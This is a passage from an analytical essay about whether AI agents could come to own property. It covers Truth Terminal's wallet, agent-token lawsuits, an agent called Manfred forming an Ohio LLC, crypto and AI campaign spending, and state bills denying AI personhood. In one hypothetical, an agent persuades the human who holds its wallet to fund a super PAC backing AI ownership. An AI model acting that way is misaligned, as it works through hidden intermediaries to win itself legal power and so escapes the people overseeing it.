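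### Who holds the assets

In October 2024 Ayrey said he was managing the wallet himself. According to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*, he said he would move it to a trust or something similar and leave its tokens alone until there was a transparent way to make decisions. Solana Compass reports that by December, moving the funds required approval from Ayrey and the other members of a Truth Terminal council.

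In January 2025 Ayrey announced the Truth Collective, a non-profit foundation to hold the wallets and the bot's intellectual property. It can hire staff, make grants and buy computer chips, according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN*. Ayrey presented it as a stopgap until Truth Terminal could become an autonomous entity. The project's official wiki later still listed this "legal container" as in progress, so the transfer of legal title may be incomplete.

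Ayrey compared the arrangement to guardianship or conservatorship, according to CoinGape's *GOAT Price Pumps 16% As Truth Terminal Dumps FARTCOIN For Goatseus Maximus*. The comparison overstates the bot's protections, because a person under a conservatorship still owns her property and a court can remove a conservator who steals it. Truth Terminal has neither protection, and if the council spent the money on its own members, someone other than the bot would have to object.

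Still, nobody holds a residual claim on a non-profit as shareholders do on a company, and its directors are supposed to spend its money on its stated purpose. If that purpose is the bot's development, the bot gets some of the practical benefit of entitlement without any change in the law on AI ownership. This weakens the self-repeal argument, because a sponsor who can get most of what he wants from existing legal forms has less reason to campaign for new ones.

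### What Ayrey would gain from a change in the law

Ayrey has been nominee, sponsor and token holder all at once, and the three roles give him different interests.

Ayrey seems very different from the fee-collecting nominee in the worked example. The bot's pitch to Andreessen included a stipend for him, but for work he could continue to do if the bot held its own wallet. He also carries the legal risk. Protos argues that he owns the assets, which would make him responsible for what the account promotes, whether its advertising is truthful, and any dealings with people under sanctions. If Truth Terminal could own the wallet and be liable for its own debts, he might bear less of this risk.

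Ayrey is more surprising as a sponsor, because sponsors should dislike entitlement, yet the official wiki lists legal personhood for Truth Terminal as a long-term goal. He may well be sincere. He would also give up less than most sponsors, since much of the wallet's contents came from strangers who thought they were giving money to the bot. An entrepreneur who had spent $50 million of investors' money on an agent could not be so relaxed about its becoming a legal person.

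In October 2024 he held 1.25 million GOAT, or 0.125% of the supply, all of it received as gifts. It would have been worth $1.7 million at the peak and less than $18,000 in August 2026. He disclosed the holding and said, in a statement quoted by IQ.wiki, that he hoped to benefit from the token but would not trade on his inside knowledge. He later promised to give his GOAT to Truth Terminal when this became practical.

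GOAT rose 16% in the day after the January 2025 announcement, while most of the crypto market fell. The rise would support the self-repeal argument if traders were rewarding a step towards legal independence, but they were probably reacting to the wallet's trades. According to the same post, the wallet had sold Fartcoin privately and used part of the proceeds to buy GOAT for the long term. Fartcoin fell by about 16% over the same period.

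Ayrey has publicly asked little of lawmakers for someone in his position. In his conversation with Agnew, published as *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he asked for no change in the law. He warned of a "deep risk" that people would treat language models as though they had souls, and remarked that many people were making a lot of money from the output of what was basically "a baby". Putting legal personhood on a roadmap expresses a hope, but it does not require anyone to draft a bill or hire a lobbyist.

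### What agent tokens entitle their holders to

According to Solana Compass, no token gives its owner a claim on Truth Terminal or its wallet. GOAT also has no cash flow. In the terms of the worked example, GOAT holders have a 0% share of the agent's earnings, so the example's thresholds do not apply to them. They would lose nothing if a law let the bot keep everything it earned.

People who hold AI agent tokens have less reason to oppose an AI's legal entitlement to its assets than an investor with a real claim on them, but they also have little reason to care about the law. They need their tokens to get attention. A good joke would raise the price of GOAT, as would a court ruling that Truth Terminal owned its own wallet.

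Some projects offered token holders more. In October 2024 the developer Shaw Walters and others launched ai16z, which they presented as a venture capital fund run by an AI agent. The name played on a16z, the nickname of Andreessen's firm, and the agent was called "Marc AIndreessen". Nelson (2024) reported that token holders would be able to influence the agent's decisions. That influence has some value, but it differs from a legal right to a share of the fund's profits.

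Prices since then have been dreadful:

- GOAT was worth $1.3 billion in total at its peak in November 2024 and $510 million by 19 December, according to Fortune (2024). MarketBeat's *Goatseus Maximus* (2025) had it at $78.5 million in September 2025. By August 2026 it was down to about $14 million.
- The ai16z token once had a total value of $2.5 billion. It was worth about $305,000 in August 2026, according to The Defiant's *Eliza Labs' Shaw Walters Says ai16z Token Is 'Dead'*, which is a loss of more than 99.9%.

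CoinMarketCap's *Goatseus Maximus* listed about 75,900 holders of GOAT in April 2026, when the whole supply was worth $18.85 million, or roughly $250 per holder. That average is a poor guide to individual holdings, because a few large holders may own much of the supply and one exchange's wallet can contain the tokens of thousands of customers.

On Olson's account, any campaign would depend on the large holders. In agent tokens, though, these may be the project's own founders. In *Beckwith v. Yu* (2026), a class action in New York over a token called Zerebro, Jonathan Beckwith alleges that the two founders, Jeffy Yu and Agustín Cortes, secretly controlled a substantial part of the supply, which had cost them nothing, and sold it to the public while faking much of the trading. If he is right, the founders he is suing are also the holders best placed to lobby on behalf of Zerebro's buyers.

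### Holders against their sponsors

Beckwith also alleges that the Zerebro agent never worked. The founders had promoted it as an autonomous AI with its own developer tools and a platform for launching more agents, and the token was supposed to be the "economic layer" for these products. According to the complaint, none of them existed in usable form. Beckwith further alleges that Yu staged his own death online as the price collapsed and later reappeared with photographs of himself holding large amounts of cash. These are one side's allegations, made in a complaint filed in February 2026.

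The ai16z dispute is further along. In January 2025 the project became ElizaOS, after a16z objected to the original name, and holders later had to exchange their tokens for new ones. In April 2026 Gorka Pikabea, a resident of Spain, sued Walters, his company Eliza Labs and others on behalf of everyone who had bought the token since its launch, according to ClaimDepot's *They Named It After a Top VC Firm*. Burwick Law, which brought the case, alleged that Walters and other insiders had run the supposedly AI-managed fund themselves and that the token swap had diluted existing holders.

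Walters called the claim "ridiculous" but settled because the project could not afford to fight it. The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026) reported in August that the project handed over its remaining treasury and available funds to a group of holders. The foundation is closing, but Walters kept the intellectual property and will continue building agents. He has promised that the project will never involve a token again.

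So holders can organise. A class action suits them well because it needs only one named plaintiff and a law firm that expects to be paid out of the winnings. The other holders may get some money without doing anything, so the suit gets around Olson's collective action problem. Lobbying can't be funded this way, because a new statute doesn't produce a payout from which a law firm could take a third.

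Both groups of plaintiffs targeted the sponsor, which fits poorly with the idea of a coalition between token holders and sponsors. The self-repeal argument tends to put the two on the same side because both profit from the same agent, but in these cases the holders' main complaint is that the sponsor took their money. Honest disclosure and an enforceable share of the proceeds would have helped them, and lawmakers could provide both without letting an AI own money.

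AI ownership might even have hurt the token holders. If the law had treated the ai16z agent as the owner of its fund and the party responsible for its debts, Walters could have told the holders to sue the agent. They might not have lost much, since the treasury was most of what they got anyway. Zerebro's buyers would be in a worse position, because they allege the money went to the founders personally. Buyers in that situation want the law to hold the people behind the agent responsible, which is more or less what it does today.

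A law granting rights to independent agents could also cause problems for sponsors, who sell tokens partly on the claim that their agents are independent. The law would presumably need some way to check that claim. Pikabea's lawyers alleged that a man named Shaw did most of the work of a supposedly autonomous fund manager. A sponsor in that position benefits if nobody checks, and would strongly dislike the identity requirements that Arbel and colleagues propose for AI-run corporations.

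### Who owns the company that Manfred formed?

In 2026 an AI agent called Manfred appeared to go further than Truth Terminal by forming its own company. ClawBank, a project that builds financial services for AI agents, announced on 1 May that Manfred had done this without any direct instruction, JBizNews reported. The company, Aineko LLC, was registered in Ohio and had obtained an employer identification number, the tax number that American businesses use. According to Claw Times, Manfred also opened an insured bank account and a crypto wallet. It quotes ClawBank's developer, Justice Conder, as believing this was the first time an AI agent had "autonomously initiated and completed the legal formation of its own corporation".

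"Its own" could mean that Manfred runs the company or that Manfred owns it. Manfred cannot own it under current law, because a stake in an LLC is property and an AI cannot own property. Filing the papers for a company does not make the filer its owner. The owner is presumably Conder or a company of his, such as Fraction Software LLC, also in Ohio, though the announcement of Manfred's achievement does not confirm this. The tax authorities also require a business applying for an identification number to name a human responsible for the business.

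Meow's *Form Your LLC in Claude* describes a similar service, in which Anthropic's Claude handles nearly all the paperwork for forming a Delaware company. The founder still has to supply a social security number, a driving licence and a selfie, which takes a few minutes, and a person owns the resulting company.

Manfred therefore shows that capacity has become easy to obtain. Redwerk's *Responsibility Gap* describes how ClawBank turned the stunt into a product, so customers can now buy a company that an agent operates from the first day.

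ClawBank's interest in reform resembles that of a state that collects registration fees. ClawBank would benefit most from a law that let AI systems own property only through a registered entity, especially one it could set up for them.

### Why the holders are not yet a lobby

Suppose, generously, that AI ownership rights would double the price of GOAT. At the token's August 2026 value, its holders would gain $14 million in total, while the hypothetical campaign described earlier would cost $4 million. As a group, they should want to pay for it. But with about 76,000 holders, the average gain would be less than $200, and no holder would fund the campaign alone unless they owned at least 28% of the supply.

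By the same calculation, at the November 2024 peak, when GOAT was worth $1.3 billion, doubling its value would have justified the whole campaign for anyone with about 0.3% of the supply. Some early buyers may well have held that much. But GOAT had lost about 60% of its value by 19 December, before most state legislatures convened for the new year. Holders are not much help in passing a bill if their wealth can disappear between two legislative sessions.

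Many holders also don't intend to keep their tokens for the years that a change in property law takes. On one day in April 2026, the value of GOAT traded was 24% of the value of the entire supply. Some of this will be the same few tokens traded repeatedly, possibly between bots, so the typical holder does not necessarily sell within a week. But people who trade this often are betting on the price over the next few days.

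Token holders are also not all US voters. Beckwith is a Canadian citizen and Pikabea lives in Spain. Both could sue in a New York court, but an Idaho legislator has no electoral reason to care what they think. Anyone with an internet connection can buy Pump.fun tokens, so a large group of holders may include very few people in any one district.

This could change if agents started to earn steady income and their tokens carried a legal right to a share of it. Holders would then resemble the ones in the worked example and have a reason to keep their tokens for years. Such tokens would probably attract professional investors, who would each own more and already employ lobbyists. For now, agents mostly don't earn such income, and even Truth Terminal, the most successful of them, became rich from gifts.

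Exchanges are better organised than any group of token holders, and crypto companies already spend heavily on American elections. But an exchange earns fees whether a token's price rises or falls. Two weeks after GOAT first appeared, Binance was offering futures on it with up to 75 times leverage, and that business did not depend on Truth Terminal owning anything.

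## How cryptocurrency holders became a lobby

Cryptocurrency is the closest recent test of whether people who hold a new kind of asset can change the law that restricts it. Tens of millions of Americans own some. The industry's political committees spent more than $300 million on the 2024 and 2026 elections, and federal policy became far more favorable to the industry after the 2024 election. But companies ran the campaign and paid for nearly all of it, and the campaign has gone much worse since 2025.

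### What the industry wanted to change

The dispute was about selling and trading tokens, since Americans were always free to own them. Under a 1946 Supreme Court test, an asset is a security if buyers put money into a common enterprise and expect to profit from other people's efforts. Anyone who sells securities to the public must normally register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and an exchange that lists them must register too. Under President Biden, the SEC said that most tokens met the test. Crypto firms replied that Congress had written the rules for company shares, and that those rules did not suit a token with no company behind it.

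The SEC enforced its view mainly through lawsuits. It sued Ripple, a payments company, in December 2020 over sales of a token called XRP, and it sued Coinbase, the largest American exchange, in June 2023. The lawsuits also hurt token holders, who were not defendants. Coinbase and other exchanges suspended trading in XRP after the Ripple lawsuit, which made it harder for Americans to sell the token.

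Tens of thousands of XRP holders signed up with a lawyer, John Deaton, who put their side to the court. This was probably the closest holders came to building their own lobby. Deaton then ran for the Senate in Massachusetts in 2024 and lost to Elizabeth Warren by nearly 20 points. In 2026 he ran against Ed Markey with about $700,000 in support from a super PAC that existed only to back him. Super PACs can spend unlimited money on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) reports that the industry's main committees backed no underdogs.

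### Companies paid and holders signed up

The main cryptocurrency political committees are Fairshake and its two affiliates: Defend American Jobs, which supports Republicans, and Protect Progress, which supports Democrats. Fairshake's main backers are Coinbase, Ripple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, each of which gave it tens of millions of dollars for the 2024 elections. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes the method as raising an enormous sum, using it to punish candidates who want stricter rules, and giving generously to allies in both parties.

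The other part of the campaign was Stand With Crypto, which Coinbase launched in August 2023 to mobilise ordinary holders. It grades politicians on how friendly they are to the industry and encourages its members to contact them. More than a million people had joined by the 2024 election. Joining is free and takes little time, so the membership figure is weak evidence of how many people would change their vote over crypto.

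Olson's theory roughly predicts this. The committees' 2026 spending comes to about $8.50 for each of 20 million holders, which few would have bothered to send, while Coinbase could pay its share out of trading fees. The SEC was also suing Coinbase and Ripple, so each had a large stake of its own in who ran the agency.

### What the money bought in two elections

White runs Tech Influence Watch, a tracker based on federal election filings. Its figures for all the crypto committees, including Fairshake, are as follows.

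| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $132.9 million | $170.5 million |
| House and Senate seats | 67 | 100 |
| Median spending per seat | $817,000 | $367,000 |
| Spending on the Ohio Senate race | $40.1 million | $64 million |
| Result for Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat they opposed | Lost | Won |

*Crypto's midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins* (Lang and Price, 2026) puts the industry's 2026 spending higher, at roughly $200 million, and its total for the two elections at about $500 million.

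The 2024 campaign appeared to succeed. Brown, a prominent critic of crypto, lost his seat, and Fairshake claimed credit. The committees also spent about $10 million supporting each of two Democrats who won Senate races, Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego. These results gave senators of both parties a reason to listen to the committees.

In 2026 Brown ran for Ohio's other Senate seat. According to *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026), the committees spent more than $40 million supporting his opponent, Jon Husted, and another $24 million attacking Brown, but Brown won. In Wisconsin the industry's ally Bryan Steil, who chaired the House subcommittee on digital assets, lost his race. The industry's best result in a competitive general election was in Nebraska, where Fairshake spent about $13.5 million against an independent, Dan Osborn, and the Republican senator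 Pete Ricketts kept his seat. The industry did better in primaries, where $30.8 million of the $48.5 million that crypto committees spent on competitive races backed winners.

A Fairshake spokesman said the network had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races in 2026, or about 92%, compared with the 91% it claimed after 2024. This rate hardly changed between the industry's best election and its worst, so it is not a very useful measure. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains that the rate is stable because Fairshake spreads small sums over races that its candidates are almost certain to win. It won all 74 of those races but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, and about half of the $154.5 million it spent went to candidates who lost.

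The committees had also become more partisan. In 2026 they spent $125.5 million to benefit Republicans and $45 million to benefit Democrats, and no more than about $1 million on any one Democrat in a general election. This was a strange choice because the industry's main bill needed Democratic votes in the Senate.

### What changed in the law

The first relief came from the SEC and did not require a new law. In February 2025, weeks after President Trump took office, the SEC dropped its case against Coinbase, and it later dropped cases against two other exchanges, Kraken and Binance. The Ripple case ended that August, leaving in place a $125 million penalty that a judge had imposed. NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) reports that the SEC's approach changed radically under Trump, who put Paul Atkins, a former adviser to the industry, in charge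 of the agency.

Congress then passed the GENIUS Act, which Trump signed in July 2025. It regulates stablecoins, tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. Issuers must back every token with safe assets such as cash or short-term government debt. The Senate passed it by 68 votes to 30, with 18 Democrats in favour. Lang and Price connect the law to the dozens of crypto-friendly legislators the industry helped to elect in 2024.

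The GENIUS Act helped stablecoin holders by requiring reserves, which make a stablecoin less likely to collapse. But it forbids issuers to pay holders interest. An issuer that keeps $1 billion of reserves in government debt at 4% collects $40 million a year and may not pass any of it on as interest. Banks wanted this ban because they feared losing deposits. A lobby that answered to holders would presumably have treated the ban as a serious defeat.

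The industry's larger goal was the Clarity Act, a bill of more than 600 pages regulating crypto markets. It would divide oversight between the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a far smaller agency that would get most of the control. It would also make the friendlier rules harder for a future president to reverse. The House passed a version in 2025.

On 15 September 2026 the Clarity Act failed to advance in the Senate. CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026) reports that 49 senators voted to advance it and 50 voted against, including four Republicans and all the Democrats who voted. The bill needed 60 votes, so it would have been seven short even with the support of those four Republicans.

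The Clarity Act failed in the same Congress that had easily passed the GENIUS Act fifteen months earlier. The industry's committees had raised about $260 million for the midterms, so a lack of money cannot explain the difference. Davis-Diver (2026), in *The Big Crypto Whiff*, points out that the industry lost the vote despite unparalleled spending on the midterms. Opponents thought the bill was too lenient, and Trump's own crypto businesses had made the subject more awkward for Democrats.

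The bill is still pending in early December 2026, but it will lapse on 3 January 2027, when the new Congress begins (Daodu, *Does the CLARITY Act Die on January 3?*, 2026). Senator Cynthia Lummis has argued that the latest text closes a loophole that Democrats objected to, but Democrats have just won control of Congress and have little reason to hurry. Two House Democrats have raised the possibility of a new version next year (EconoTimes, *Horsford, Gottheimer Point to Possible New CLARITY Act Version in 2027*, 2026). Crypto committees spent about $1 million to help re-elect one of them, Steven Horsford of Nevada, which may prove a better investment than the $64 million spent in Ohio.

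### How much the holders mattered

The change of administration probably explains most of the change in enforcement, because the president chooses who leads the SEC and the SEC can drop its own lawsuits. Fairshake stayed out of the presidential race, but Trump took donations from people in the industry and courted crypto owners, some of whom may well have voted for him as a result. Republicans were not always on the industry's side, however. The SEC filed the Ripple case during Trump's first term.

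The companies deserve more of the credit for the GENIUS Act. A new president could not have won 18 Democratic votes in the Senate on his own, and Democrats who had seen Brown lose in 2024 had an obvious reason to avoid a fight with Fairshake.

Effects of the holders themselves are much harder to find. In a 2024 Harris poll for the investment company Digital Currency Group, about a fifth of voters in six swing states called crypto a major issue. But the company had a commercial interest in the answer, and people call many things major issues without voting on them. There seems to be no good study that compares holders with otherwise similar non-holders to check whether a candidate's position on crypto changed their votes.

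Fairshake seems not to have expected many people to vote on crypto. Its advertisements have mostly been about other subjects, but it would probably have focused them on crypto if it were trying to reach millions of voters who cared about their tokens. Ties to the industry can also hurt candidates. Lang and Price note that some progressives won support in the 2026 Democratic primaries by attacking their opponents' crypto ties.

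Companies still used holders to justify their positions in public. Before the Clarity Act vote, Coinbase's vice chair, Ryan VanGrack, argued that "tens of millions of Americans" were investing in products without clear oversight. This argument has more public appeal than saying that Coinbase would prefer a smaller regulator. AI companies could cite the owners of agent tokens in the same way, even if those owners never organise anything themselves.

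The crypto precedent is less encouraging for anyone who wants AI systems to own property. The crypto lobby's quickest gain came when an agency stopped suing people, but AI systems can't own property whether or not anyone sues. A court will not recognise an AI's claim to own a house. A friendly official could ignore the nominees who hold assets for AI agents, but could not make the agents owners. That would take a statute or a court ruling, and the crypto lobby has had the most trouble with statutes.

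The crypto companies were rich before they became politically powerful. Coinbase had millions of customers and a steady income from fees. No company yet has a comparable income from AI agents that depends on whether the agents can own things.

### What the AI industry's committees wanted

The AI industry copied Fairshake's methods for the 2026 midterms. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) calculates that AI developers and a few wealthy individuals gave more than $180 million to super PACs and other political groups connected with the industry. The groups had not spent all of this on campaigns by election day. White's tracker counts $79 million in spending across 68 seats, with $50.2 million benefiting Democrats and $28.8 million benefiting Republicans.

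Most of the money came from two opposing networks. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws. Its largest donors include Andreessen Horowitz founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, although Sledge notes that Anthropic barred a nonprofit linked to the network from spending the company's donations on elections.

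Their largest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million for him (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so it is unclear what Leading the Future gained.

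After that, the committees became cautious. Sledge found that, as of late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won. On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Stigler expected politicians to follow a majority that felt strongly about an issue, and AI seems to be becoming such an issue.

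Stan, Sledge and Campaign Legal Center do not list AI ownership or personhood among either network's aims. In *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, Stan (2026) describes the companies' main purpose as blocking state AI rules and punishing the legislators who promote them. These aims make sense because the AI developers sponsoring the networks already own their models outright.

Andreessen gave the chatbot Truth Terminal about $50,000, and his firm is a chief backer of Fairshake, so he would be the most likely person to connect AI agents, crypto money and Washington. But he gave Leading the Future 500 times as much as he gave Truth Terminal, and that money went towards campaigning for national AI rules.

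A national rulebook could still affect AI ownership by accident. If Congress overrode state AI laws in very broad terms, it might also remove the state bans on AI personhood. AI systems would not become owners, because courts treated them as objects before any state passed a ban. But this would remove an obstacle to AI ownership without anyone having lobbied for AI rights. A carefully drafted law would probably leave property and company law to the states.

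### When an AI's money passes through a human donor

An AI agent that wanted to fund a campaign would need a human or a company to make the donation. Federal law prohibits giving in someone else's name, usually known as using a straw donor. The United States Code's *Contributions in name of another prohibited* (2014) applies to anyone who makes such a donation, knowingly lends their name to it or knowingly accepts it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Contributions in the name of another; cash contributions* gives the standard example, in which a donor receives money from someone else, the "true contributor", and gives it to a candidate or committee without disclosing where it came from.

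*Contributions in the Name of Another are Strictly Prohibited* (2014), guidance from the Federal Election Commission, warns that making a donation in someone else's name can lead to substantial fines and jail. A campaign that discovers such a donation must refund it to the original source, if known, or it may give the money to the US Treasury.

These rules fit AI agents badly, because the true contributor has to be a person. The *Person* entry in the Code of Federal Regulations covers individuals, corporations and other organisations, but not software. Suppose an agent persuades the man who holds its $1 million wallet to give $100,000 to a super PAC that supports AI ownership. If the money is legally his, this is probably an ordinary donation, and the super PAC will report his name. The public would not learn that an AI had decided where to send the money.

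If the man instead holds the wallet for a sponsor and gives the sponsor's money in his own name, the sponsor is the true contributor and both may have broken the law. Giving through a company does not solve the problem. Campaign Legal Center alleged in one complaint that unknown donors had used Ardleigh Impact Corporation, registered in Delaware in 2023, to hide the source of more than $2.5 million given to six federal committees. Anyone who funded an agent-run company so that it could make political donations would risk the same accusation.

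Legal capacity for AI would make election rules easier to apply. An AI-run corporation like those Arbel and colleagues propose would count as a person under these rules because corporations already do. It could give to super PACs in its own name, though not directly to candidates, and it would be illegal for it to donate in a human's name. Repealing the limits on AI ownership would therefore let AI systems contribute openly to campaign finance, but it would also make the money easier for voters to see.

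Truth Terminal's wallet probably couldn't fund an American campaign anyway. Federal law bars foreign nationals from donating, and Ayrey is a New Zealander, so he could not legally give the money himself unless he had become a US citizen or permanent resident.

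## State laws that deny AI personhood, and who opposed them

In 2026, the AI industry's political committees did not campaign on whether AI systems should be able to own property, but several state legislatures voted on it. Legislators in twelve states have introduced bills since 2022 to deny AI systems legal personhood or consciousness, and four states have enacted one. These bills test the fourth premise of the self-repeal argument, that people who profit from AI-directed wealth can organise better than the public. A bill to stop AI systems from ever owning property gives such people an obvious occasion to object, but hardly any have.

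### Four laws, two of them only definitions

Idaho passed the first of these laws in March 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman 2026) traces the law to worries about animals and natural resources. The bill's sponsor, Representative Tammy Nichols, told a Senate committee that the agriculture industry had brought her the issue because it feared that personhood for animals would interfere with its business. When a colleague asked whether nonhuman personhood was causing any problems in Idaho, she replied that her bill was "proactive".

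Idaho's law denies personhood to AI systems, nonhuman animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects. Nichols had to replace her first draft, which left out the word "nonhuman" and arguably also covered human beings and corporations. The final version protects any company or other legal entity that the state recognised before July 2022.

Utah's 2024 law is more thorough. It forbids courts, agencies, local governments and the legislature from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI systems, along with plants, weather and astronomical objects. It defines personhood to include the rights of legal persons other than individuals, so an AI system cannot have the status of a company either. However, an ordinary statute can't bind a later legislature. *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (Alexander and Caviola, 2026) argues that such laws mainly restrain judges, who might otherwise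 recognise AI personhood through case law.

The other two laws, which define "person," do less. North Dakota's 2023 bill originally banned personhood for AI systems, animals and corporations, but legislators replaced the ban with a general definition of "person" for interpreting the state's code. Tennessee's April 2026 law excludes artificial intelligence, algorithms, software, computer hardware and any type of machine from the code's definition of "person," according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy. Such a definition governs how courts read existing statutes, but it probably would not prevent the legislature from creating a new type of AI entity under a different name.

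This difference explains most of the disagreement about how many states have banned AI personhood:

- Liebman counts two, Idaho and Utah, because he does not regard North Dakota's definition as a prohibition. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* names the same two.
- SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, written before Tennessee acted, adds North Dakota to make three. Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023) had also described North Dakota's law as a ban.
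- Alexander and Caviola count four in September 2026, including Tennessee. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, put the number at four or more in November.
- Larger figures include bills that have not passed. The Regulatory Review counted at least nine states in June, while Alexander and Caviola's total is twelve.

As of December 2026, four states have laws that exclude AI systems from personhood, but by Liebman's test only Idaho and Utah prohibit AI personhood outright.

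Bills elsewhere have been popular but have not always passed. Oklahoma's House voted 94 to 2 in March 2026 for a bill denying AI personhood. The sponsor, Representative Cody Maynard, told reporters that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, and that he wanted to stop companies from blaming accidents on their software. BillTrack50's *HB3546* lists the bill as dead on 14 May, after it reached the Senate. There is no sign that anyone with an interest in AI ownership killed it, and many bills die because the session ends before a vote.

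Most sponsors have been Republicans, but the idea appeals to both parties. In September 2026, Representative Adrielle Camuel, a Kentucky Democrat, proposed a law under which AI would not count as a person and could not shield anyone from criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

### What Ohio's bill would do

None of the four enacted laws lists the financial powers that AI systems lack. Ohio's House Bill 469 does, which makes it the most useful of the bills for testing the self-repeal argument. Representative Thad Claggett introduced it in 2025, and a Missouri bill uses much of the same wording. The text of Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* contains these main provisions:

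- Sections 1357.02 and 1357.03 declare AI systems non-sentient, deny them personhood and make any marriage to one void.
- Section 1357.04 voids any appointment of an AI system as an officer, director or manager of a company.
- Section 1357.05(A) denies that AI systems can own, control or hold title to property, including financial accounts and digital assets.
- Section 1357.05(B) attributes all assets that an AI system generates or manages to the person responsible for it.
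- Sections 1357.06 to 1357.08 make the owner or user responsible for any harm, require owners to supervise their systems, and void any attempt to hold the AI itself liable. Developers and manufacturers may be liable for defects.
- Section 1357.11 limits when a victim can sue a parent company or major stakeholder for what a subsidiary's AI did.

The remaining sections require safety measures and prompt reports of serious accidents, and prevent owners from escaping liability by calling a system "aligned".

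Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, supported the marriage ban because a spouse can make financial and medical decisions. The ban also drew jokes, including a monologue by the television host Stephen Colbert.

The ban on corporate office would affect agents such as Manfred, whose company, Aineko LLC, is in Ohio. A human would have to be listed as the manager but could still do whatever Manfred recommended, so the clause might only create more work for nominees. The property clause has a similar gap. It denies legal recognition to an AI system's control of an account, but the bill sets no penalty for letting an agent operate a wallet, so an agent with the key could still use it as before.

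### The owners who already get the money

Section 1357.05(B) matters most for the self-repeal argument because it gives the AI's wealth to "the person responsible for the AI system's development, deployment, or operation". This is about as favorable as the law could be to a company that builds and runs its own agent.

A sponsor that owns its agent outright has no financial reason to want AIs to own assets. In the earlier worked example, such a sponsor had a claim worth close to $10 million, and this clause would raise it to the full $10 million by removing the remaining legal risk. If the agent could instead own its assets and needed a custodian at $5,000 a year, the sponsor's claim would fall to $9.95 million, even if the agent kept nothing for itself.

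The clause would satisfy fewer people when several are involved with the same AI. Suppose one company trains a model, a second builds a trading agent on it, and a customer runs the agent with $10,000 of her own savings. Any of the three might claim to be the responsible person, and read literally, the clause could take the customer's savings away from her. A court would presumably avoid that result, perhaps by treating her as the operator. People who lost such disputes would want a clearer rule about which human owns the money, since letting the AI own it would not help them.

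Nominees and token holders could also lose out. A nominee who only holds title, and has no part in building or running the agent, may not be the responsible person, in which case the assets might belong to the sponsor. Holders of an agent token would have the same problem unless they had a contract with the sponsor, which GOAT holders never had. They would have reason to oppose the clause, but their best remedy would be an enforceable claim against the sponsor.

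The bill gives sponsors a better reason to complain by making them, rather than the agent, liable for accidents. Under existing company law, however, a sponsor could put the agent in a subsidiary, and section 1357.11 would generally protect the parent company. The protection fails if the parent deliberately underfunded the subsidiary, used the corporate structure to deflect liability, or directly controlled the AI while trying to shield itself. That last exception could apply to many sponsors, since they tend to control their agents closely. They would want a narrower exception, which they could get without making AI systems legal persons.

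The clause therefore weakens the third premise for the sponsors with the most money at stake. A ban on AI systems owning property would, by itself, leave some doubt about who does own it. The clause also gives the property to the sponsor, which satisfies sponsors who might otherwise have opposed the ban.

### Who turned up in Ohio

The House technology committee held three hearings on the bill. Ohio House of Representatives' *Technology and Innovation* page lists six witnesses.

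| Hearing (2025) | Witness | Organisation | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 October | Thad Claggett | Ohio House, the bill's sponsor | For |
| 4 November | Brendan Steinhauser | The Alliance for Secure AI | For |
| 4 November | John Crisp | Falcon Forge AI, LLC | For |
| 13 November | Stephanie Stock | Ohio Advocates for Medical Freedom | Interested party |
| 13 November | Cory Scott | Center for Cybersecurity and Privacy Protection, Cleveland State University | Interested party |
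| 13 November | David Edmonson | TechNet | Against |

The only opponent was TechNet, a trade group whose members include several leading AI companies. It objected that the definition of AI could cover "any data-driven or rules-based software" and that the liability rules posed "an existential risk" to developers, according to Ohio Capital Journal's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*. It also argued that product liability law already dealt with negligent or defective design, so separate rules for AI would only add uncertainty and lawsuits.

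These are the objections of companies that own AI systems and don't want to pay for what other people do with them. A bill could have met all of TechNet's requests and still banned AI systems from owning property. Scott, who was broadly sympathetic to the bill, shared some of TechNet's concerns. He pointed out that the bill's definition of AI would include spellcheck and GPS navigation. He disagreed with TechNet about product liability, which he said generally doesn't cover software, but he wanted an exemption for open-source developers because liability could cost them too much.

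In Ohio, an advocacy group defended the public by supporting the bill, although the fourth premise is that the public, which bears the costs of AI ownership, will be too scattered to defend itself. Steinhauser argued that the bill would close a loophole through which a corporation could deploy an AI agent, let it cause harm and then deny responsibility. One company with AI in its name also supported the bill. Nobody representing token holders, nominees or the makers of autonomous agents appears on the list.

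The committee page showed no further hearing by November 2026, even though Claggett chairs the committee. He had promised amendments, particularly to the definition of AI. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the 2025–2026 legislature ends.

### Smart contracts that nobody owns

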